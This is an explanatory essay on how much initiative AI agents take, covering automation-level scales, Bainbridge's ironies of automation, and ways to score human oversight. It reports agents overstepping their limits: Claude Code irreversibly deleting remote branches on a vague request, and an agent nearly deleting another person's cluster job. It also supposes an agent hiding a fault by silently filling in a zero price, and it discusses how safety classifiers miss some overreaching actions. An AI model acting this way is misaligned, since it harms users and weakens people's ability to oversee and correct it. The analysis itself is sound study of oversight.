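# How much initiative an AI agent should take: levels of automation, the ironies of automation, and whether wanting control goes with overseeing well

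## What it means for an agent to take initiative and for a person to oversee it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in software or the world, not only by answering questions. Agents now send email, buy things, change files and run commands, and somebody has to decide whether the agent may take each step alone or must ask first. Designers of aircraft, power stations and factories have made similar decisions for decades when dividing work between people and machines, and researchers have studied how the people cope.

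Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches". Programmers keep their code in a repository and work on separate versions of it called branches, some on their own machine (local) and some on a server they share with colleagues (remote). The agent could list the branches that nobody has touched for months and stop there. It could also propose which ones to delete, or prepare the deletion and run it once the programmer agrees. Or it could delete the branches and report afterwards.

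Something like the last version has happened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes a case, adapted from an internal incident log, in which the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The request was vague, the programmer may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion was irreversible.

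Initiative is how much an agent decides and does before a person has approved it. In this case the agent took initiative by deleting without asking and, less obviously, by first deciding which branches counted as old and whether "branches" included the shared ones. Much of an agent's initiative consists of filling such gaps in a request. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

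The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside one from Anthropic that stresses how a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. The branch-deleting agent fits both, so the difference matters little here. Lassiter and Bent use "autonomy" for a system's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is different from initiative. An agent that could work alone all day has plenty of autonomy, but it takes very little initiative if it runs in a mode where it asks before every command.

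### What agents may do unasked at the end of 2026

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened dots, its always-on personal agents, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Dots look for ways to help before the user asks. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy without needing approval, but starts a refund request only once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, and that a new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect background work. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set some of the limits themselves by defining what their dots may do alone.

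Makers of other agents set different rules for when the agent must ask for approval. Claude Code by default asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. In its optional auto mode, it reads files and edits those inside the project without asking, while a separate AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks riskier actions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode called "Ask for approval", which OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends for most tasks. In that mode, Codex edits files in its workspace and runs routine local commands without asking, but asks before it uses the internet or leaves the workspace. The French company Mistral is more cautious with its agent Work, which, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system.

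The same edit to the same file can require a click to approve in one product and go through without one in another. This may partly reflect differences in risk, but it is clearly also partly the designer's choice.

### Oversight, and how to score it

Someone who uses Claude Code types a request, watches the commands go by and interrupts when one looks wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that does the work. Oversight is narrower. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define it in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to mitigate risk.

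Personal agents fit this definition imperfectly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, describes oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must assign and train people. Nobody assigns or trains the owner of a dot. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both user and overseer, but their example is a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic system's mistakes, and a radiologist has years of practice at reading scans. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the seminar that the European Union's AI Act does not require private end-users to conduct oversight at all. A person who approves an agent's refund request on a phone is therefore doing an overseer's job without being prepared for it.

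Oversight performance is how well a person in fact catches and corrects the system's errors while letting correct work through. Both halves matter. Take an invented overseer who reviews 200 actions by an agent, of which 20 are harmful and 180 are fine:

| | Person stops it | Person lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is harmful** | 14 (caught) | 6 (missed) |
| **Action is fine** | 9 (false rejection) | 171 (correctly passed) |

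Each row yields one rate:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{harmful actions stopped}}{\text{all harmful actions}} = \frac{14}{20} = 70\%$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{fine actions stopped}}{\text{all fine actions}} = \frac{9}{180} = 5\%$$

Suppose another person reviews the same 200 actions and refuses every one. This stops all 20 harmful actions, for a detection rate of 100%. It also stops all 180 fine actions, so the false rejection rate is 100% and the agent has accomplished nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, states, "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion," where a hit is an error caught.

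Overall accuracy is no better as a single score, because when harmful actions are rare, a person can look accurate by approving everything. Someone who does that is right about 180 of 200 actions, or 90%. The hypothetical overseer catches 14 harmful actions that this person would have let through, but scores only 92.5%.

The two rates still mix a person's ability to tell harmful actions from fine ones with the same person's readiness to refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates them. It measures the ability as sensitivity,

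$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(D) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $D$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false rejection rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the invented overseer that comes to 0.52 + 1.65, or about 2.17. A more suspicious colleague with exactly the same sensitivity might catch 91% of harmful actions and reject 20% of fine ones. On this workload the colleague would stop about four more harmful actions and refuse 27 more fine ones, without being any better at telling them apart. Somebody who stops actions at random has a sensitivity of zero, whatever share they stop.

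The same trade-off appears in the classifier that Anthropic built to stand in for a human approver. A fast filter, tuned to err toward blocking, missed 6.6% of a small set of real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower check of the actions it flagged cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Filling in the table is harder with real agents. Whether the branch deletion belongs in the harmful row depends on what the programmer meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Detection rates measured from a handful of planted errors are also imprecise. With 14 catches out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. And a misnamed file and a wiped database each count as one error, despite the difference in severity.

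### Four conditions for effective oversight

Langer and colleagues hold that effective oversight depends on four conditions: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The list comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which defines each one. An attentive, well-meaning person can still miss six harmful actions out of twenty, possibly because of how the task is designed.

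Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to decide well. An approval prompt that shows only a delete command and a name pattern provides little epistemic access, because the programmer cannot see which branches match or who owns them. Causal power means that the overseer can change the outcome. A programmer who is asked before the deletion has this power, but one who is only told afterwards does not, unless a colleague has kept a copy. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to have an effect, such as a stop button that does not work.

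Self-control means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues argue that if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind drifts, the oversight fails even though the person has the right information and a working button. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. The person who refuses everything doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a programmer on a deadline who mainly wants the prompts to go away. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. Users of personal agents face that conflict all the time, because they want the task finished and are often the only human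 check on how the agent finishes it.

Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. But they deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, and they count knowledge as sufficient when it is enough for the overseer to achieve the relevant objectives, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight went wrong than for scoring it. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, and the two rates are a rough measure of this.

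Giving an agent more initiative can improve some of the four conditions and worsen others. If Claude Code asks the programmer about fewer commands, the programmer has less tedious work and may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but also knows less about what the agent has been doing and learns of some of it too late to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar tension in 1983, when she argued that automating most of a job can make the person's remaining share harder.

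### Wanting control, feeling in control, and overseeing well

Discussions of human control over AI tend to combine four things that researchers have to measure separately. Stated preference for control is how much control a person says they want over the agent's actions, which a survey can measure. Felt control is how much control the person reports having while using the agent. Logs record the use of controls, meaning the prompts the person answered, the plans they edited and the tasks they stopped. Oversight performance is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing which actions were harmful, so it is also the easiest to leave out.

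A person can want control over an agent and still oversee it badly. A programmer may insist on approving every command and feel in charge, yet answer each prompt within seconds and approve a mistaken deletion.

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The second observation may well be right, but the 93% figure does not establish it. The invented overseer accepts 177 of 200 actions, or 88.5%, and does a respectable job, catching fourteen harmful actions. Someone who refused 23 actions at random would have the same acceptance rate but would catch only two or three.

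People can similarly feel in control when they are not. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Users can also be unsure what control they have. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

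If wanting control, feeling in control and overseeing well went together, makers could ask users how much control they want, build that, and expect good oversight to follow. Evidence on whether they do comes from decades of work on older automated systems and from studies of AI agents, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The first question is how much an agent should do before a person approves it, given how well people catch its mistakes. The second is whether people who say they want more control oversee agents better, and whether designs that users prefer because they offer more control lead to better oversight.

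## Grading an agent's initiative on the levels-of-automation scale

In the 1970s, people working with remotely operated undersea vehicles already had to decide how much a machine should do before a person approved it. Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, for instance to search the sea floor or recover an object. The operator can steer every movement of the arms or leave part of the work to a computer.

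Sheridan and Verplank wrote that they had neither computers that could do everything nor the understanding to build them, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. So they described the arrangements between manual work and full automation and graded them by level.

### The ten levels

Most people know the scale as a ten-line list, which comes from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints the list and credits page 287 of that paper. Johnson and colleagues describe the 1978 original as a three-page table with one column for the human's part, one for the computer's, and arrows between them to show which step had to wait for which. Later work mostly uses the 2000 version, so the levels below follow it.

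| Level | What the computer does | What the person must do before anything happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Find the options, choose one and carry it out |
| 2 | Lists every option | Choose one and carry it out |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose one and carry it out |
| 4 | Suggests a single option | Take up the suggestion or ignore it, and do the work |
| 5 | Suggests an option and carries it out after a yes | Approve |
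| 6 | Announces an action and goes ahead when a set time has passed | Nothing, though a veto in time stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and reports when the person asks | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and reports when it sees fit | Nothing |
| 10 | Runs everything by itself and takes no account of the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the person carries out every action, but the computer's influence grows as the level rises because it does more of the choosing. For example, the computer shows the operator of an underwater arm every way to grip a cable at level 2 but only one at level 4, where the operator has to think of any alternatives unaided.

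Level 5 is the first level at which the computer does the work itself, but only after the operator approves. Researchers call this management by consent, and they call level 6 management by exception. If the operator is away and doesn't respond, the arm stays still at level 5 but moves at level 6.

At level 6, the computer in the 1978 version informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 version allows the human only a restricted time. An operator with ten minutes has quite a different job from one with ten seconds, yet both count as level 6.

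At level 7 the person can no longer stop the action and can only repair the result. At levels 8 to 10 the person can't count on being told about the action.

A coding agent told to "clean up old branches" could respond at several levels of the scale. It is at level 3 if it lists the stale branches and stops, level 4 if it proposes which ones to delete, level 5 if it deletes them once the programmer agrees, and level 7 if it deletes them first and reports afterwards.

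### Four stages of the same job

The scale's ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting, but somebody first has to find out what is going on. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent.

A smoke detector samples the air and detects whether something is burning, so gathering and analyzing information are fully automatic. People still decide whether to leave the building or use an extinguisher, and they do it themselves. If the owner connects the detector to a sprinkler, choosing a response and carrying it out become automatic too. A single level of automation for "the fire system" would hide the difference between the two installations.

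MITRE's caption for the ten-level table limits it to "decision and action selection", so the two earlier stages need a rougher grade. NASA slides on automation define the level at any stage as how much of the person's mental and physical work the automation replaces. They also define a combined measure, the degree of automation, which rises when automation extends to later stages or when the level within a stage increases. A fire detector with a sprinkler has a higher degree of automation than a detector alone.

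In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level of automation as a choice the designer makes separately for each function, so guidance might be at one level and object recognition at another. The level for a given task can also change over time as needs change.

### The user's role as the grade

The computer is the subject of every line in the ten-line list. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead names its five levels after the user's role. From lowest to highest autonomy, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. To show the differences, the paper imagines one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. At every level, the user asks the agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came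 out in 2022.

As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it, and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent, which drafts a plan. The user edits the plan directly and keeps some of the tasks, perhaps the data analysis. If the agent starts to invent references, the user can take over its part.

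A consultant gives the agent direction. The agent plans and works for long stretches, then returns to ask which literature to explore further. The consultant can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to edit its output or take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The approver can see the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for comments on it. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with the format of the final report. The agent may ask a consultant what the report needs to do, whereas it shows an approver the format it has already picked and asks for approval.

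An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other way to affect the work.

The model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout, so the differences come from design alone. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have high autonomy on a simple, narrow task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency.

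Lassiter and Bent use "autonomy" to mean the ability to act alone, while others use it to mean the freedom to do so, and this double meaning is older than AI agents. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues call the ability self-sufficiency and the freedom self-directedness. NASA let the early Mars rovers do less alone than they could, because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants, over-trust. Initiative, like autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, is a matter of freedom.

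Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's design from its competence, but the test they propose for its level measures competence at least as much as design. They would run the agent on a set of tasks with no user, then with more and more help until it passes a threshold, and infer its level from the help it needed. An agent built never to ask for anything would come out below level 5 if it failed half its tasks, although nobody designed a role for its user.

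### Grading an email and calendar agent

Take an invented agent that looks after one person's email and calendar. It handles five kinds of action, each under a different rule.

| What the agent does | Ten-level grade | Who gathers and analyses | Who chooses | Who carries it out | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers three times for a meeting with Priya, a colleague | 3 | Agent | User, from the agent's three | User | Collaborator |
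| Writes a reply to Priya and sends it after the user clicks "approve" | 5 | Agent | Agent, with the user's consent | Agent | Approver |
| Declines a clashing invitation after ten minutes unless the user cancels | 6 | Agent | Agent, subject to a veto | Agent | No good match |
| Puts a hold in the user's own calendar and sends a notification | 7 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Observer |
| Archives newsletters and keeps a log that the user can open | 8 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Observer |

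The declined invitation fits none of the five roles well. An approver would have to say yes first, and an observer could not cancel that one action without switching off the whole agent. Feng and colleagues designed their levels for whole agents rather than single actions. This agent probably counts as level 4, with the user as approver, because it mostly works alone and asks before it writes to people.

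The five actions average 5.8 on the ten-level scale, or about 6, but only one of them gives the user a limited time to veto, which is what level 6 means.

A second agent might differ in two rules. It archives newsletters only after the user approves (level 5), and it answers Priya without asking the user and only keeps a log (level 8). Both agents have an average of 5.8 and a highest level of 8, but only the second can send Priya a reply that the user hasn't approved. It could promise her a report by Friday, and the user might not learn of the promise until then.

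The average also depends on how one counts. The first agent averages 7.6 per action on a day with forty newsletters, four calendar holds, three invitations to decline, two replies and one meeting to arrange. Averaging the levels is not strictly valid, though, because there is no reason to think the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

One remedy is to grade separately what the agent can affect. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five user roles and add a five-level scale of reach, which they call agency. At the first level, the agent only reasons about text it is given. At the second it can use safe local tools, and at the third it can read outside sources but not change them. At the fourth it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and at the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and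 final submissions. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it, so a sent email is just as hard to take back if the user approved it.

The two email agents differ on this second scale. The first acts most freely on newsletters, which the user can move back to the inbox in seconds, while the second acts most freely on messages to other people. Still, the user has to notice a mistake before undoing it. If the first agent mistakes an invoice for a newsletter and archives it at level 8, the user could easily restore it but may not learn of the mistake until a payment reminder arrives.

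Unlike the grades by stage, the single number also doesn't show how much of the gathering and analysing the agent does. The agent does all of it in every row, while the ten-level grade climbs from 3 to 8. Suppose Priya has sent a second message, from her private address, to say that she is ill all week, and the agent overlooks it. The three meeting times it offers at level 3 are then useless, and so is the reply it submits for approval at level 5. The user can choose a time or refuse the reply, but only on the basis of what the agent found. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the user has causal power over the reply but poor epistemic access.

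A grade also depends on what counts as one action. The title of the 1978 table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied it to everything complex systems do. Suppose the user approves the agent's plan for a dinner with eight colleagues. The agent then sends eight invitations, reminds two people who haven't answered and books a restaurant. The plan was level 5, but each email was level 7 or higher. Both grades are correct, and a company that wants to reassure its customers is likely to quote the lower one.

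### The dispute over levels as a description

Johnson and colleagues have a more basic objection. They argue that a level describes who does which part of a job but leaves out how the person and the machine depend on each other while they do it.

They start from the functions in the 1978 table: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. A single scale mixes work on the task (getting, selecting and starting) with teamwork (requesting, approving and telling). The order of the levels is also doubtful, because whoever gets the options can filter them. If the person has no other way to learn what was possible, a computer that only offers a list may have more power than its low level suggests, as with the three useless meeting times.

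Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table has no function for stopping. A person who gets a warning in plenty of time must be watching the computer's work and able to interrupt it. The researchers suspect that the omission comes from picturing the work as a series of turns, when in most teamwork both sides are active at once.

Johnson and colleagues would have the designer write down what the person and the computer need from each other, instead of assigning a level. The person needs the computer's reasons and some idea of its confidence to approve an action well. The computer needs the person's preferences and constraints to select a good action. Some of these dependencies are hard, such as an approval that must come before the action can start. Others are soft, such as a progress report or an unprompted warning, and the work can go on without them. Johnson and colleagues believe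 that support for soft dependencies separates great teams from good ones. They base this on their own observations and on research about human teams, not on an experiment with machines.

The objection applies to the email agent. Two versions of it could both hold the reply to Priya at level 5. One shows a draft and a button to approve it. The other also says that it found two addresses for Priya and searched only one, and asks whether the user keeps Friday afternoons free. The user of the second version is much more likely to catch the mistake, even though both versions get the same grade.

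The scale covers only two parties, a human and a computer, so it doesn't account for a classifier that checks an AI agent's commands. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode allows a command, the command runs without the programmer's consent, which puts it at about level 7. It would get the same grade if there were no classifier.

Some organisations that tried to work with levels gave them up. Bradshaw and colleagues report that a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to abandon the debate over how to define them. The task force reasoned that a mission consists of many changing functions, often simultaneous, and each can have its own division of labour. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a similar experience in aviation, where several airlines had written a strict hierarchy of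 levels into their policies. But pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that can't be ranked in a single order. The airlines eventually let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

The human-factors researcher David Kaber is among those who defend the levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to him, he accepted that the results of individual experiments conflict, but wanted to keep the levels because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. He also pointed to the car industry, where the engineering society SAE adopted a set of levels for driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the SAE taxonomy excludes automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving. They also rightly reject the argument that designers have nothing better,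 since a lack of alternatives does not make a tool accurate.

Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, offers a stronger defence of the levels by limiting their use to the start of a project, to find out which divisions of labour are feasible. Johnson and colleagues' analysis of interdependence would follow once there is a detailed design or prototype to study. Wickens (2017), one of the creators of the 2000 model, would also rather revise than replace the existing model. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, he argues that researchers can meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some respects and elaborating it in others. In Kaber's summary, one reason for the changes is that people's responses do not vary smoothly from one level to the next.

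Part of this disagreement is about prediction, mainly whether higher levels leave people worse at recovering when the automation fails, and only experiments can settle that. For describing AI agents, Kaber's order of work seems sensible. A designer who puts replies at level 5 has decided that no reply is sent without the user's click, but must still decide what to show next to the button. A list of what the user and the agent each need is more useful for that decision than any number.

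### What a grade leaves open

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. They work best when applied to one action at a time, because they make vague promises precise. A company that says its agent keeps users in control may mean that users must approve each email before the agent sends it (level 5), that they have thirty seconds to cancel it (level 6), or that the agent notifies them afterwards (level 7). One product can also need different levels for different actions. OpenAI's dots are at level 5 for refund requests and at level 7 or higher for looking up a shop's price-match policy.

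Feng and colleagues write that more autonomy does not necessarily make a better AI agent, and they present their five sketches as descriptions, not recommendations. The Defense Science Board's task force made a similar point about Sheridan's levels, complaining that people often took them for steps of increasing difficulty on the way to a better machine. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work by experts, even if the agent is capable of more. They think the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions include closed environments, where the agent's mistakes can't reach the outside world, and tasks so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

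The choice between level 5 and level 7 for the reply to Priya depends on three things the scale doesn't cover: how often the agent writes a bad reply, how much harm a bad reply would do, and whether a user who has just approved forty good ones would notice a bad one.

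## Working out what automation leaves for the person to do

The user still has work to do, whether the agent asks before it sends each email or only reports afterwards. Bainbridge (1983) asked what this kind of work is like in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep things like temperature and pressure within limits. By an irony, she means a situation that turns out the opposite of what one would expect. One irony is that designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, and then depend on that operator whenever something goes wrong.

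### The tasks left over

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Mostly the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced. The operator also has to cope with the designers' mistakes, which Bainbridge considers a major source of trouble.

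Users of AI agents are left with similar tasks. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, for example, the approver has to do whatever the agent can't or shouldn't do alone. But a plant's designer knew which tasks were automatic, whereas an AI agent will attempt almost anything a user asks for, including tasks it does badly, so the user also has to find out which tasks it does well.

### Taking over

To take over from the automation, an operator needs practised skill, knowledge that comes to mind quickly and an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge argues that operators lose all three when they only watch.

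An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may take over like a beginner. The operator may then struggle to tell whether odd readings come from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than usual.

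Fine timing hardly matters when supervising an AI agent, because a programmer can edit a file at any speed. Diagnosis matters with both AI agents and automated plants, and it requires knowledge. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. She mentions a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

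Many users of AI agents are already in the position of those later operators. A shopkeeper who has never programmed, for example, has no programming skill to lose by asking an agent to build an online shop. If the agent reports that it has repaired the payment page, the shopkeeper can check that a test purchase goes through, but not that the page stores card numbers safely.

Operators also need time to build a picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, they would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge thinks the picture in their heads consisted more of predictions and decisions about what to do next than of remembered readings. Someone is out of the loop when they have stopped taking part in a task and no longer know enough about it to step in well. A programmer is in this position when they come back after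 three hours to find an agent asking whether it may overwrite a database table.

The programmer has much more time than the plant operator. Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. Where a process can run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and stop it by hand. Where it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and she says the plant should not exist if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Most agent work leaves enough time for a person to respond. The question about the database table can wait until tomorrow, and meanwhile the programmer can read the log and inspect the files. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

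Having time to work out what the agent did is no longer an advantage if the agent has already sent the email or is halfway through moving customer records. The user must also be willing to use that time, and someone who delegated a task to save an hour is unlikely to spend an hour reconstructing the agent's work.

### Watching for rare errors

Monitoring is hard, though it sounds easier than taking over. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concludes that people cannot watch for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

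Bainbridge calls this task "impossible", which may be too strong. In a 2017 review that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch writes more mildly that the quality of visual monitoring deteriorates after about 30 minutes.

The half-hour limit applies most directly to a user who watches an agent's commands scroll past. Approval prompts change the task because each one calls for attention like an alarm, though most appear when nothing is wrong. Bainbridge also observed that people do not monitor a system well after it has worked acceptably for a long time, which applies both to users who watch commands and to those who approve them. Her question about the alarm applies to Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. The programmer has little reason to look at an action the classifier has allowed, even though it lets some overreaching ones through.

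An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the controller can't compensate any more. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI agent can hide a fault in a similar way. If a program crashes because a price is missing, the agent might fill in a zero, and the program then runs but produces wrong invoices. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks the user can see.

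### Judging decisions that the person could not have made

Bainbridge considers the next irony more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. The computer decides faster, using more factors and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's sense of what is acceptable isn't a good standard.

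This is only partly true of AI agents. A user can't keep up with an agent that reads forty files in a minute, and the shopkeeper couldn't judge the agent's code however slowly it worked. But Bainbridge was writing about decisions that someone could specify completely. "Clean up old branches" is not a complete specification, and the programmer knows better than the agent what it was meant to cover. Even if agents become much better programmers than their users, users will still be the authority on what they wanted.

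A user can also judge the result instead of the decisions that led to it, by running the program or comparing an invoice with the order. This is often much quicker than doing the work, but not always. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

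### Why a better system may need a better-trained person

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training, because their operators get much less practice than those who deal with alarms all day. If a programmer gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year and it fails at one in ten, the programmer gets about two chances a week to practise diagnosing its failures. That drops to one chance a year if the agent fails at one task in a thousand.

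Whether the training is worth the effort depends on how much harm a failure could do. A power company has to prepare for rare failures because one could be catastrophic, while someone whose agent sorts newsletters can put up with a rare failure.

Bainbridge also worried about motivation, since monitoring is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill, partly because it assures them that they could take over if they had to. So people may want control for reasons other than distrust of the machine.

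### Accidents since 1983

Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's claims with later accidents and found close matches. On one cruise ship, the captain and the staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, raised its steering limits to silence alarms and left the bridge. When the ship began to swerve, the second mate took manual control and made the swings larger, much as Bainbridge had predicted. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured.

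In another case, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea.

The 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline in Michigan is probably the case most relevant to AI agents. For more than 17 hours, the operators thought a gap in the flow of oil was causing the alarms, and they twice restarted the pumps, which forced more oil out through the break. They called in supervisors, who made the same mistake. The operators and supervisors had far more time than a pilot does, so a user who can pause an agent and think won't necessarily find the right explanation.

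Strauch adds another irony, that automation can hide a lack of skill that was there from the start. In 1994 a passenger plane crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. The captain had failed a flight examination twice before passing, and he usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. On that plane he still had to control the speed himself, and in bad weather he let it drop until the plane stalled. An AI agent could similarly hide a user's inexperience from colleagues and even from the user.

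These cases don't show how often takeovers fail, because successful ones seldom lead to an investigation. Strauch also notes that accidents have become rarer. In the United States, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in 1983, but when he wrote, the most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet had been in 2013. He attributes this partly to better equipment, procedures, safety oversight and training. Automation can therefore make a system safer overall even if people handle the remaining failures badly. But aviation improved with the help of trained crews and accident investigators, which the owner of a personal agent doesn't have.

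### Whether doctors lose skill when AI helps them

Researchers have recently tested whether people who work with AI lose skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

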